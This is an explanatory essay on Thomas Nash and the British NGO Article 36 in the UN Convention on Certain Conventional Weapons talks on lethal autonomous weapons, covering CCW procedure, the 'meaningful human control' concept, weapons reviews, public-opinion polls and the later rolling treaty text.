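# Thomas Nash and Article 36 in the UN debates on lethal autonomous weapons

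## What is the CCW, and who spoke there for Article 36?

Article 36 is a British non-governmental organisation that campaigns for limits on weapons. Thomas Nash, a New Zealander, set it up with Richard Moyes in 2011 and was its founding director. From 2014 to 2016 he spoke for it in Geneva at United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty through which states ban or restrict particular kinds of arms.

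Nash and his colleagues wanted new law from the CCW. On the first day of the first meeting, his colleague Laura Boillot (2014), in *Remarks to the CCW on autonomous weapons systems, 13 May 2014*, asked states to work towards an international legal instrument that would require "meaningful human control over individual attacks". Article 36 uses "meaningful human control" to mean the human understanding and decision that it says every individual attack must have. Two days later Nash (2014), in *Remarks to the CCW on autonomous weapons systems, 15 May 2014*, called for a prohibition on weapons that do not allow such control, and said that a new legal instrument seemed necessary to make the point explicit.

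### How the CCW works

The treaty's full title gives two grounds for acting against a weapon: that it is "excessively injurious", or that it has "indiscriminate effects". Both come from international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. *Autonomous weapon systems* (2015), a statement by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), says the CCW "is grounded" in that law. Three of its rules come up constantly in the talks. Distinction means that attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack if the likely civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Precaution requires those planning an attack to take feasible steps to check the target and spare civilians.

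The Convention itself contains only general provisions on who may join and how members can add to it. Its prohibitions are in separate protocols. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists five, covering fragments that X-rays cannot detect in the body, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and unexploded munitions left behind after a war. Any member state may propose another. The laser protocol, adopted in 1995, banned a weapon before anyone had used it, and speakers at the 2014 meeting repeatedly cited it as a precedent for autonomous weapons.

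States join each protocol separately. In July 2023 the Convention had 126 parties, but only 109 of them had accepted the laser protocol and 97 the one on explosive remnants. A state can therefore help negotiate a protocol and never join it. A protocol on autonomous weapons would bind only the states that joined it.

The parties make decisions at annual meetings, and roughly every fifth year a larger Review Conference replaces the annual meeting. Between these meetings, groups of experts do the detailed work. Each group needs a mandate, an agreed text setting out what it may do. According to UNODA, a mandate may be to study a problem or to negotiate a new protocol. These tasks are very different, and much of the diplomacy on autonomous weapons has been over single verbs in the mandates.

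The first mandate shows how limited a group's mandate can be. In November 2013 the parties agreed to hold four days of informal talks the following May to "discuss the questions related to emerging technologies" in this area. *Report on Activities*, by the coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (Wareham 2014), reproduces the text. The chair was to report back "under his own responsibility", so governments did not have to agree to the report and were not bound by it. The mandate for 2015, which UNODA has published, repeated these terms and allowed up to five days.

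In December 2016, the Fifth Review Conference created a more formal body, the Group of Governmental Experts. It was due to meet twice in 2017, but key states had not paid their dues, campaigners complained in a statement published by Human Rights Watch (2017) that October. The group did not meet until November. Under a later mandate, quoted in a United Nations document (2025), the group was to go beyond discussion and formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". That instrument might be a treaty or a non-binding declaration.

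The CCW's states parties decide by consensus, which means a decision needs no votes in favour but fails if any of them objects. This is more a settled practice than a written rule. The United Nations' *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006), for example, refer decisions to Article 8 of the Convention and do not use the word "consensus".

Consensus applies to procedure as well as substance, so a state that dislikes the direction of a discussion can object long before there is a treaty text. Wareham noted that a single government could have stopped the 2013 mandate, and that campaigners were not sure of it until it passed. Thirteen years later, at the Seventh Review Conference, Russia blocked the agenda on the opening Monday. Løvold (2026) reported from Geneva, in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, that by the end of the week Russia had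 also refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. The states agreed to "elaborate" an instrument instead.

### What an organisation like Article 36 can do there

Non-governmental organisations attend the CCW as observers. Under the United Nations draft rules of 2006, they may sit in on public meetings, submit papers on subjects they know well, and receive the conference documents on request. They may speak only if the presiding officer invites them and the plenary approves. The draft also allows the conference to meet in private, for example to negotiate proposals. On paper, then, observers' access is less secure when states are negotiating a text than when they are talking in general terms.

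In practice, campaigners have been able to take part a good deal. At the May 2014 meeting, nine organisations spoke after the states in the general exchange of views. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots brought 40 people, asked questions from the floor and held a side event every day. Article 36 left its papers at the back of the room, and Boillot pointed delegates to them in her statement. Campaigners occasionally speak as invited experts, with more time and a place on the programme, as Moyes did in 2016.

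Observers have no part in the CCW's decisions. They cannot vote or object, and the power to object matters more because the CCW hardly ever votes. An organisation that wants something has to persuade a government to ask for it, and any other government can then block the request by objecting.

Observers' right to speak also depends on the states. *CCW Operates in the Dark for Lowest Common Denominator Outcomes* (Varella and Acheson, 2023) reports that in November 2023 Russia objected to observers speaking at the annual meeting except in informal mode. A year later Russia proposed stricter terms, under which each organisation could make one informal statement, after the states had finished all their business, and "only in a nonpoliticized manner". Austria, Germany, the United States and others refused. Because the states could not agree on the rules of procedure, the whole meeting was informal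 (Varella, 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*). Observers still spoke, including Boillot, whose statement of 14 November Article 36 (2024) published, but Russia's objections had taken up most of the first day.

### Nash and the founding of Article 36

Before he took up autonomous weapons, Nash worked in diplomacy and then campaigned against landmines and cluster bombs. He grew up in Palmerston North. In 1995, while still at school, he joined a delegation to France to protest against nuclear tests in the Pacific, as he recounted in Massey University's *Disarmament campaigner in social entrepreneur role* (2018). After university he worked in Geneva as assistant to New Zealand's disarmament ambassador, Clive Pearson.

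Accounts of his next job differ. A short biography by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) says he worked for the New Zealand and Canadian foreign ministries, in Geneva and Ottawa. Scoop's *Cluster bomb campaign thanks Thomas Nash* (2011) says he was in Ottawa with Mines Action Canada, a non-governmental member of the landmines campaign, and Massey University also says he went there to campaign. Both versions could be true, but the Scoop and Massey accounts, which are fuller, don't mention a post in the Canadian government.

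From 2004 until 31 January 2011, Nash coordinated the Cluster Munition Coalition, the alliance of organisations behind the 2008 treaty that banned cluster bombs. States negotiated that treaty outside the CCW. Moyes had worked on the same campaign. In a 2014 interview with UNA-UK, a British association that supports the United Nations, Nash said the two of them had wanted to take up new areas and could find no body with the freedom to work on "any weapons issue that needed attention". Autonomous weapons were therefore one subject among several, and he said the bombing and shelling of towns was taking up most of his time.

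The organisation is named after Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires each state to check whether a new weapon would break international law, a procedure known as a weapons review. The name is awkward in these talks because some governments present those reviews as the answer. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament monitoring project, reported that a few delegates at the 2014 meeting suggested national reviews would be sufficient. Nash answered this argument in Article 36's *Opening statement on autonomous weapons to CCW expert meeting, April 2016* (2016), saying that states had created the CCW partly because they realised that national reviews would not catch everything and that they would need a place to ban weapons together.

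Article 36 was also a founding member of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which Human Rights Watch (2017) describes as a coalition formed in October 2012 to seek a pre-emptive ban. Nash sat on the Campaign's leadership body, but the Campaign had its own coordinator and made its own statements, which are not automatically his or Article 36's.

Nash returned to New Zealand in 2017, according to his profile at The Conversation, and later became a regional councillor in Wellington. In 2018, Massey University mentioned a recent article in which he called for a ban on autonomous weapons.

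### Who spoke, and when

Five people presented Article 36's case at the meetings below.

| Date | Meeting | Speaker | Occasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 May 2014 | First informal meeting of experts | Laura Boillot | Opening remarks |
| 15 May 2014 | First informal meeting of experts | Thomas Nash | Law and weapons reviews |
| 13 and 17 April 2015 | Second informal meeting of experts | Boillot | General debate; the way ahead |
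| 15 April 2015 | Second informal meeting of experts | Nash | Challenges to international humanitarian law |
| 12 and 13 November 2015 | Annual meeting | Nash | General statement; debate on autonomous weapons |
| 12 April 2016 | Third informal meeting of experts | Nash; Richard Moyes | Opening statement; expert presentation |
| 22 November 2017 | Annual meeting | Maya Brehm | General exchange of views |
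| 24 November 2017 | Annual meeting | Moyes | Science and technology |
| 11 April 2018 | Group of Governmental Experts | Brehm | Human control |
| 26 August 2024 | Group of Governmental Experts | Elizabeth Minor | General statement |

The names for April 2015 come from photo captions that Article 36 (2015) printed beside its statements. A fourth intervention that week, on the characteristics of autonomous weapons, has no named speaker. Brehm also addressed the 2015 meeting, but Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2015 CCW Meeting of Experts* lists her as an expert from the Geneva Academy, a law institute, so she was not speaking for Article 36. The entries for November 2015 and August 2024 come from Article 36's *An urgent priority for humanity* (2015) and *No reason to delay negotiations* (2024), which both name the speaker.

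Two of Article 36's published statements have the wrong year. The text of Nash's first remarks is dated "Thursday 15 May 2015", but the meeting took place in May 2014, and 15 May was a Thursday in 2014 and a Friday in 2015. A statement to the annual meeting is headed Wednesday 21 November 2017 but is from 2018. In it, Article 36 (2018) looked back on that year's expert group and asked for a mandate for 2019, and 21 November was a Wednesday in 2018, not in 2017. The statement does not include the speaker's name.

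The two entries for November 2017 are for statements made the week after the Group of Governmental Experts held its first session, not to the group itself. Brehm addressed the annual meeting, where Article 36 (2017) urged the parties to confirm the group's mandate and fund an early session in 2018. Moyes spoke two days later about new weapons technology in general, and the text that Article 36 (2017) released gives directed energy and nanotechnology as examples.

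No statement by Nash to the Group of Governmental Experts has been found. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2017 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists speakers at the first session, including the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, Human Rights Watch and several other organisations, but not Nash or Article 36. The list is incomplete, since the United Nations' log of the morning of 14 November, *Group of Governmental Experts of the High Contracting Parties to the CCW* (2017), shows brief contributions from the ICT for Peace Foundation and Birmingham City University that are missing from it. Nash could in principle have asked a question from the floor without being listed, but a prepared statement would very probably have appeared. The earliest known Article 36 statement to the group is Brehm's from April 2018, which Minor (2018) published the same day in *Drawing a line*.

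## Why did Nash and Article 36 ask for a new treaty in 2014–2016?

Article 36 had settled on its main idea before the CCW took up autonomous weapons. It called for a ban on fully autonomous armed robots in March 2012. Its *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper on British policy, made that ban part of a larger demand that international law require meaningful human control over individual attacks. The ban would cover any weapon that failed to meet this requirement. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, credit the organisation with moving human control to the centre of the debate.

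### From the law of war to a new treaty

Boillot started from existing military practice, telling the CCW on 13 May 2014 that people expect soldiers to control when, where and how they use weapons, and with what effects, and that existing law assumes this control. At a side event six months later, Boillot (2014) said in *Remarks on autonomous weapons systems at CCW, 13 Nov 2014* that the principle is implicit in the law but that no rule states it.

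On 15 May 2014, Nash argued that international humanitarian law requires commanders to make "deliberative case by case judgements" about whether individual attacks are lawful, and that a human must always make these judgements, whatever equipment helps. On 15 April 2015, he added that computation is not equivalent to human reasoning "within a social framework" and that machines do not make legal judgements. Article 36's *CCW experts meeting on autonomous weapons* (2015) shows that Boillot had used almost the same words two days earlier.

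In *Key elements of meaningful human control*, an Article 36 background paper for his expert presentation in April 2016, Moyes tied this to the text of the law. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I puts duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and those are people, who must verify the target, choose the weapon, and call the attack off if circumstances require it. A target must also offer a military advantage at the time of the attack, so somebody has to assess it then. If engineers program a weapon to fire at the heat pattern of an armoured vehicle, the weapon runs a process whose results the commander has tried to anticipate, and does not apply any of these rules itself.

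Moyes's argument would still hold if the technology improved greatly. Others in the campaign relied on technical limits. Noel Sharkey of ICRAC told the 2014 meeting that no reliable method existed for such weapons to comply with the rule of distinction, and Israel answered that it was "unfounded" to say they never could. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, raised a harder objection for Moyes. According to Wareham's record, he argued at the same meeting that well-designed robots could save civilian lives by behaving better than soldiers. If he is right, insisting on human judgement would mean more civilian deaths. The closest Moyes came to answering this was to say that a commander who assesses a smaller area over a shorter time can judge the risk to civilians more accurately. That is plausible, but he offered no measurements, and a good enough sensor might outweigh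 the effect.

An "attack" can include several strikes on several objects, but Nash said on 15 April 2015 that it must be "bounded in time and space", tightly enough for a commander to gather the information needed to make a judgement. Moyes warned that if a weapon can go from target to target for days, a government might come to treat the whole operation as one attack, and a single approval at the start would then seem to satisfy the law. A commander could approve the operation on its broad expected results even though some of the strikes within it would be illegal if judged separately.

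Nash based the case on the principles of humanity as well as the rules of targeting. In May 2014 he said the principles of humanity require "deliberative moral reasoning, by human beings, over individual attacks". He thought the Martens clause was relevant here. Under this provision of 1899, states are to heed the laws of humanity and "the dictates of the public conscience" where no other international law covers a case. He called that day for a prohibition, grounded in the principles of humanity, on both the weapons themselves and attacks carried out without human control. In the instrument that Boillot had asked for, the prohibition would follow from a positive obligation to keep control.

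### The four factors

In his April 2015 remarks Nash listed four things that reduce a user's control over a weapon that finds its own targets:

- more time in operation;
- a larger area to search;
- broader "proxy indicators";
- more people and objects nearby that fit those indicators.

A proxy indicator is something a sensor can detect, such as heat or shape, that stands in for the thing the user wants to hit. Article 36's briefing paper of May 2014 used two examples of weapons already in service to illustrate the problem. The first, a sensor-fused weapon, searches a set area and fires at the first object that matches its programmed parameters, such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine. A tractor, a lorry or a school bus might also match, and neither manufacturers nor governments had published which civilian objects would. The second was Brimstone, a British anti-tank missile that can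 search for targets by radar. Users can confine its search to a chosen area, but that was not enough in Afghanistan, where the rules of engagement also required a person to monitor the missile until impact.

A hypothetical example shows how the factors work together. Suppose a flying weapon attacks any vehicle with the engine heat of a large diesel. A commander first sends it for ten minutes over one square kilometre of desert, where a drone has just filmed only three armoured vehicles, and then for 24 hours over a town of 30 square kilometres. In the desert, the commander knows what the weapon can hit, unless another vehicle drives in during those ten minutes. In the town, several hundred buses, lorries and fire engines also match the indicator and move about all day, and the armoured vehicles may have left by evening. The second search lasts 144 times as long and covers 30 times the area,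 with perhaps a hundred times as many matching objects. The indicator is equally broad in both places, but in the town it can lead the weapon to hit a bus or fire engine and kill the people inside.

A commander who can control a weapon in one place may not be able to control it in another. Moyes added that a large area of sea may be easier to understand than a small area of land, so time and area are a fair guide to control only when comparing places of similar complexity.

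His paper put the factors into a wider scheme based on two premises: that most people find a machine applying force with no human control unacceptable, and that a person who presses a button whenever a computer prompts it, without understanding why, is not really in control. He then proposed four elements of control. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent to its users. The user should have accurate information about the intended outcome, the technology and the place. A person should make a judgement and act on it while the information is still good, and should be able to intervene later if the weapon keeps operating. Finally, the commander should be accountable, and so should those who produce and maintain the system.

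None of these has a threshold. Moyes gave the example of a weapon attacking a group of fighting vehicles spread over a wider and wider area. At some point the commander knows too little about the area to make a legal assessment, and Moyes conceded that neither existing law nor his own list defines that point.

### "Too vague" and "premature"

France called the concept "too vague" at the April 2015 meeting, according to Wareham. Friendlier observers had a similar worry. Participants at a 2014 ICRC expert meeting agreed that human control was important but were less clear about what would make it meaningful. Horowitz, Scharre and Sayler told CCW members that they needed to discuss what the principle "actually entails".

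In 2015, Boillot answered that states that found the idea vague should ask for meetings devoted to it. Moyes answered that states have to define "meaningful" and would also have to define "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient". He also suspected that some diplomats disliked the phrase because states had not written it. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) credited the phrase with a "constructive ambiguity" because it let states talk without first settling where automation ends and autonomy begins.

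This is a good defence of the phrase as a topic for meetings, but a weaker one of it as treaty language, because an army needs to know before an attack whether it is obeying the rule. The law of war already has open terms, such as "excessive" civilian harm, which has no numerical threshold, so a vague term could still work. But states would have to agree on much more than the word "meaningful". By April 2016, Roff and Moyes (2016) accepted in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* that the content of the principle "must now be addressed".

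Article 36 also gave a weaker reply on 15 April 2015, when its unnamed speaker told the meeting that whether a government finds the concept useful "probably depends on whether you want to develop fully autonomous weapons or not". France is a counterexample, because it found the concept too vague but said that same week that it did not intend to acquire such weapons. The speaker welcomed France's statement in the sentence after the one quoted here.

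At the May 2014 meeting, France and the United States said it was too early to define autonomous weapons because the technology was not yet in use, while Austria and Germany wanted the meeting to produce a fuller definition (Boulanin and Grip, *Humanitarian arms control*). American officials also thought it was too early to discuss a ban or any other specific policy, according to the Arms Control Association's *Autonomous Weapons Stir Geneva Debate*.

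In April 2016, Nash sensibly suggested that delegates who found the weapons hard to define could work on what human control requires, since many of them had also said that weapons should always be under human control. Moyes took the same approach in his working definition of them as weapons "operating with elements of autonomy and without the necessary forms of human control". This approach doesn't require anyone to predict the technology. Boillot had responded in 2015 to the charge that a ban was premature, saying that states designed the CCW to produce new prohibitions, so a prohibition was a reasonable goal.

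### "Human judgment" as the alternative

The United States preferred its own standard, from a 2012 Pentagon policy that requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American delegates also said that people set the criteria and the machine matches what it detects against them, so weapons do not make decisions. This is very close to what Nash and Moyes said about machines and law.

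Nash replied in 2016 that human judgement "implies at least a certain level of human control". Moyes's paper explains that a person who judges an attack unlawful needs some way to stop it. He also thought the word "appropriate" depended too much on context.

They were right about the logic, but the larger disagreement is over when people have to make the judgement. The American delegation described human input across the development, fielding and use of a weapon, including the decision to deploy it. Article 36 wanted a judgement on every attack. In the invented example, a well-tested weapon and a careful decision to send it over the town for a day might meet the American standard but would not meet Article 36's.

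### Does existing law suffice?

At the 2014 meeting, Nils Melzer of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, a lawyer invited by the chair, called existing law "adequate". Matthew Waxman of Columbia University, another invited lawyer, said a ban was unnecessary and might carry moral costs, and that requiring meaningful human control could call many existing systems into doubt. By April 2016 the United Kingdom appeared to be the only state to have explicitly ruled out new law, according to Article 36's *The United Kingdom and lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Moyes (2020) noted in *From "pink eyed terminators" to a clear-eyed response* that the UK still saw no need for new law in 2020.

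Article 36 made this objection easier by saying that the law already implies human control, which leaves open why a treaty is needed. The best answer is in Moyes's account of what an attack is. The law requires a judgement for each attack but doesn't say how large an attack may be, so a state could call a long autonomous search one attack and follow the rule while making it meaningless. Waxman's remarks, as Wareham summarised them, do not address this. However, Moyes's argument is a forecast, and he named no government that had yet tried to do this.

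It is also possible to accept the premise about human beings without accepting Moyes's conclusion. Moyes quoted Marco Sassòli, a law professor in Geneva, as saying that international humanitarian law is addressed only to human beings. But at the CCW in May 2014, Sassòli had argued that states should interpret existing law to fit these weapons, and that the weapons might one day be better than people at weighing military advantage against civilian risk.

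On Waxman's other point, about existing systems, Article 36 asked governments to explain how they kept control over missile defences, sensor-fused weapons and sentry robots. It did not say which of these, if any, would fail its test. A government that had such weapons had reason to want to know before agreeing to the principle.

### Weapons reviews and the "legal pause"

Canada, the Czech Republic, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States pointed to national weapons reviews in the opening debate of April 2015, and a year later at least eight states gave their views on such reviews, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2016).

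In 2014 Nash welcomed the interest in reviews and said only that reviewers would need a shared understanding of meaningful human control. He was more critical in April 2015. He said that compliance was low and transparency lacking, that states had no common standard and read the law differently, and that nobody knew how to assess the level of control that makes a weapon legal. He also asked what ensures that forces use a weapon only as intended, since a reviewer looks at its normal, intended use and not at individual attacks. A reviewer might reasonably approve the invented weapon above for use in the desert.

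The briefing paper *Article 36 reviews and addressing Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* makes the case most fully. It reported that fewer than thirty states were known to have a review process (Article 36, 2016). No international body oversees the reviews, and no state has to publish them. Only a state considering acquiring an autonomous weapon would review it, usually through a small team of mostly lawyers. The paper also found a lack of evidence that reviews had ever kept a problematic weapon out of service, but this proves little because reviews are so secret and a state that rejected a weapon would not have to tell anyone.

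Some of these problems could be fixed. The Netherlands told the 2014 meeting that its own committee considered ethical, technical, social and political questions as well as legal ones. A speaker quoted in the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons systems* (2016) said the talks had led states to pay "unprecedented levels of attention" to their duty to review weapons.

But better procedures would not solve the main problem, which is that reviewers have no agreed rule on human control to apply. Even conscientious reviewers could reach different answers. Moyes added that autonomy could stretch the idea of an attack, and reviewers would then judge the weapon by the stretched idea. This is a strong argument for a common standard but a weaker one for a treaty, because Melzer had proposed that governments write joint guidance for reviews and seek consensus on ethical limits. Article 36 objected that nobody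 would have to follow such guidance.

Nash also criticized weapons reviews more broadly, saying in a September 2015 interview that there was "virtually no public scrutiny" of new weapons compared with new medicines or most consumer goods. He thought landmines and cluster bombs might never have come into use if states had reviewed them with humanitarian effects in mind (Article 36, *'Virtually no public scrutiny'*, 2015).

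Nash was just as sceptical of a recommendation, made at the April 2015 meeting, that states take a "legal pause" and allow development to continue. He asked whether that was a pause or a decision to pursue the weapons. In his experience, states that opposed a ban would argue that they already had the weapons and no treaty prohibited them, so the weapons were legal. He challenged the meeting to name weapons that states had allowed to be developed and later restricted. The 2008 cluster bomb treaty is an example from his own career, but if anything it supports his case because, as Boulanin and Grip note, the main producers and users of cluster bombs had stayed outside it.

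A real pause also posed difficulties. Austria proposed in 2014 that states freeze development and testing. France objected that this would hamper civilian research on the same technology, and Spain wanted to settle the scope of a freeze first. A note in Article 36's 2014 briefing paper said the group did not object to robotics or civilian uses, but it did not explain how to freeze weapons development without slowing civilian work.

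### Does accepting human control lead to a ban?

On 12 April 2016 Nash said that acknowledging the need for human control "necessarily leads to a prohibition of lethal autonomous weapons systems". He then explained that Article 36 understood those systems to be the ones that operate without the necessary human control. On that definition he was right, but the definition did not set how much human control was necessary, so a government could agree with Nash without banning any weapon it owned or planned to buy.

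The United Kingdom came close to doing so. It said that its weapons would always be under human control and that it would not develop lethal autonomous weapons, and it opposed new law. Article 36 complained that Britain had never explained what it meant by human control, and that its idea of an autonomous weapon was so futuristic that it excluded nearer-term systems. These complaints were fair, but they concern how much control is necessary, and Nash's use of "necessarily" does not answer that question.

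Nash's colleagues made weaker claims. Boillot said in April 2015 that a requirement of control was "likely to lead" to the prohibition of certain weapons or certain uses of weapons. Moyes wrote that Article 36 had always presented the idea as a way to structure the debate, not as its conclusion.

The requirement and the ban would not have quite the same effect. A rule about attacks would permit the invented weapon in the desert and forbid it over the town, while a ban on developing and producing the weapon would rule out both uses unless the drafters wrote an exception. The wider campaign treated the two as equivalent. Wareham wrote in 2015 that one would be a positive obligation and the other a negative one, "but the result is the same". Moyes allowed for the difference when he said that systems could be unacceptable "either by design or by their manner of use".

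States also treated meaningful human control and a ban as separate matters. Article 36's *Autonomous weapons, meaningful human control and the CCW* quotes the chair's 2014 draft report, which recorded that many speakers thought meaningful human control "could be useful to address the question of autonomy" and that others wanted further study. Wareham named ten states that had stressed meaningful human control: Austria, Croatia, France, Germany, Ireland, Mexico, the Netherlands, Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. None of the five states that called for a ban (Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan) was among them. Germany, one of the ten, said that the concept might not be a legal principle but could guide discussion.

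A year later Wareham counted 18 states with an interest in the concept (the accompanying footnote lists 19), and this time Ecuador was in both groups. On the last day of that meeting, Boillot asked for talks dedicated to a prohibition and suggested the UN Human Rights Council as a further place for discussion. Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom each said they had no plans ever to acquire fully autonomous weapons, but none of them supported a ban or any other new law. Campaigners had adopted Article 36's vocabulary, and Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) quoted the group's explanation of the term.

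### The poll of 1,000 Americans

Article 36 also brought evidence about public opinion to the 2014 meeting. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst who was in its delegation, presented a survey of 1,000 Americans at a side event. She had first published the results on the blog Duck of Minerva. In the survey, 55% opposed autonomous weapons, nearly 40% strongly, while 26% were at least somewhat in favour and 18% were unsure. People with military ties were more opposed than the general public, and active-duty troops were the most opposed.

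Article 36 linked the poll to the "public conscience" in the Martens clause. The United States rejected that kind of argument at the same meeting, saying it would require the law to change whenever public opinion did.

In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016), Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, tested how firm the opposition was. He asked some Americans directly for their view of the weapons and gave others a scenario first, for example that the weapons would protect American troops or work better than the alternatives. Without a scenario, 48% were opposed and 38% in favour. Support rose when the scenario made the weapons seem more necessary, and Horowitz concluded that it was too early to say that the weapons violate the public conscience.

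In *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), Carpenter objected that the scenarios gave people reasons to favour the weapons but none to fear them, such as civilian deaths or malfunctions. Carpenter argued that such a survey measures when people will set their moral views aside, not what those views are. Horowitz replied in *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016) that he had never claimed to measure the public conscience, only to show that opinion depends on how the issue is presented. He had left out harmful scenarios because Carpenter's own poll had already shown that most people started out opposed.

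In both surveys, more Americans opposed the weapons than supported them when they were given no reasons for either position. Both polled only Americans, so they are weak evidence for a claim about the conscience of the public in general, and neither included a question about how much human control an attack should have.

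## What did Article 36 ask of the expert group from 2017, and what did it get?

Article 36 wanted the Group of Governmental Experts to start with the same question of how much human control an attack needs. On 22 November 2017, Brehm told the annual meeting that it would be most productive to hold a discussion devoted to what that control should consist of. Article 36 published her statement.

At the expert group's meeting in late August 2018, 88 states concentrated on keeping human control over the use of force, according to UNA-UK's *Minority of states block progress on regulating killer robots*. The meeting ran until 1.15 in the morning after its last scheduled day and produced a single recommendation, to go on exploring "options for an outcome". That November, Article 36 praised the group's constructive way of working but regretted that it had not been "more ambitious in terms of the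 political way forward". Article 36 asked for a 2019 mandate that would add "concrete proposals for a legal response" to the discussion of control.

### Nash's appeal to New Zealand

Nash was back in New Zealand by then and still wanted a ban. In *The truly killer app literally kills*, a 15 April essay for the news site The Spinoff, Nash (2018) urged the prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, and the disarmament minister, Winston Peters, to have the country's diplomats side with the states already asking for a ban under international law. He wrote that there was little time left because weapons makers were close to letting machines choose targets. He mentioned an American research project on swarms of drones that would carry out every step of a strike.

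Nash told sceptical readers that other governments would listen to New Zealand despite its size, because they were keen to have it on their side. He said he had seen diplomats bump fists after securing its vote. He also argued that a ban was possible, citing the bans on exploding bullets, blinding lasers, landmines and cluster bombs, and the missile talks between the United States and the Soviet Union. These precedents show that states can give up weapons, but they don't show that states will give up one that the major military powers are still developing.

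New Zealand joined a call for negotiations in September 2025 and told the CCW a year later that it favoured a legally binding instrument. It did not mention Nash's essay, and there is no known link between the two.

### From one ban to two bans and a set of duties

In his essay, Nash asked for a single prohibition, as he and his colleagues had done in Geneva. Article 36 later moved to a more detailed proposal, which Minor set out for a British parliamentary inquiry in April 2023 in *Written Evidence (AIW0017)*. By then Moyes was also coordinating the wider campaign, which had become known as Stop Killer Robots.

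Minor began by defining autonomous weapons broadly, as weapons that use sensors to determine where and when force will occur, without a person setting the specific time and place. A computer checks the sensor data against a "target profile", a pattern such as a certain shape or heat signature that the weapon treats as a target, and the weapon applies force if the two match. Moyes had developed the idea of target profiles in a 2019 paper, and it is close to the "proxy indicators" in Nash's 2015 remarks. Minor stressed that a profile also matches objects that nobody means to hit, as the engine-heat profile in the earlier invented example matches buses.

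In 2016 Moyes had defined autonomous weapons as those without the necessary human control, so a ban on all of them followed from the definition. Minor's definition also covers weapons that are under good control, probably including some missile defences, and a treaty would then have to sort them. She proposed that it should:

- prohibit systems triggered by "the presence, proximity or contact of a person";
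- prohibit systems that users cannot adequately understand, limit in time and area, or otherwise keep under meaningful human control;
- oblige states to use all other weapons with meaningful human control.

The first of these bans is worded almost the same as the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty against landmines. It would apply however much control the user had. Even a commander who sent a weapon after three soldiers in an empty desert, knowing exactly what it would do, would break it. Minor's reasons for the ban were that such weapons treat human beings as objects and that biased systems could kill people on the basis of race or gender.

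Armoured vehicles are a hard case for the dignity argument, because a weapon that looks only for the vehicle also kills the crew. Minor did not explain why this is more respectful of them than targeting them directly. The distinction between targeting vehicles and targeting people is easier to defend on legal grounds, because a tank remains a military object, whereas a soldier who surrenders or is badly wounded becomes protected, and a sensor may not detect the change.

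Minor also repeated questions that Moyes had written for governments in 2019. One was whether forces should keep a weapon out of places where civilian and military objects are mixed if it will target both. A government that answered yes could not send the invented weapon over the town. Others were whether it is acceptable for users not to know which physical features a machine-learning system has learned to look for, and whether users should set the number of strikes in an attack. The questions contain no numerical limits, but answering them would commit a government to far more than a general statement in favour of human control would.

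### Article 36's comments on the rolling text

The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, introduced the rolling text in 2024. On 26 August, Minor told the group that the text was a good summary of the main obligations and that there was no reason to delay negotiations. She said it lacked a requirement that users have a working understanding of the weapon and of the place where they use it, a ban on anti-personnel systems, and any treatment of human rights law, including outside armed conflict. The next day Article 36 called "lethal" an unnecessary qualifier. It accepted that software that only advises on targets fell outside the definition, but said that such tools were reportedly already contributing to serious civilian harm.

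Minor had expected many useful parts of the text not to "survive the week", but most of them lasted much longer. Early the next year, Article 36 was more hopeful. In *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the ‘rolling text’*, it judged that the draft could and should be the basis for negotiating a treaty. It still found no clear requirement that users understand the weapon, and too little about systems that target people. It also objected to the words "an integrated combination" in the definition, because a weapon's sensors, computers and munitions may be in different places.

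The draft called for "context-appropriate human control and judgement". In 2016 Moyes had complained that "appropriate" depended too much on context, yet Article 36 now supported a text that relied on the word. The measures listed under the phrase make this change easier to understand. They included limits on types of target, duration, area and scale, which are close to the factors Nash had listed in 2015 and would have made "appropriate" less vague.

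Speaking for the wider campaign on 1 September 2025, Minor urged states to keep the definition broad so that both the prohibitions and the duties would cover the full range of problems (Stop Killer Robots, 2025).

### The 42 states and the United Kingdom

Four days later Brazil read out a joint statement for 42 states, 39 of them parties to the Convention and three observers. The states considered the rolling text a "sufficient basis for negotiations" and were ready to begin them within the CCW, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). France was among them, though it had called meaningful human control "too vague" ten years earlier. However, delegates were still debating the meaning of "context-appropriate human judgment and control" that week, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous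 weapons digs into details* (2025).

The United Kingdom did not sign. In *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* (2025), Article 36 pointed out that British officials kept calling the CCW their preferred forum and had led a joint statement that May to keep the talks there. It described joining the 42 states as "a very low level of ask" and, without giving evidence, blamed Britain's refusal on "the knee-jerk anxiety of its bureaucracy". It also conceded that the draft did not ban anti-personnel weapons and that this was unlikely to change soon.

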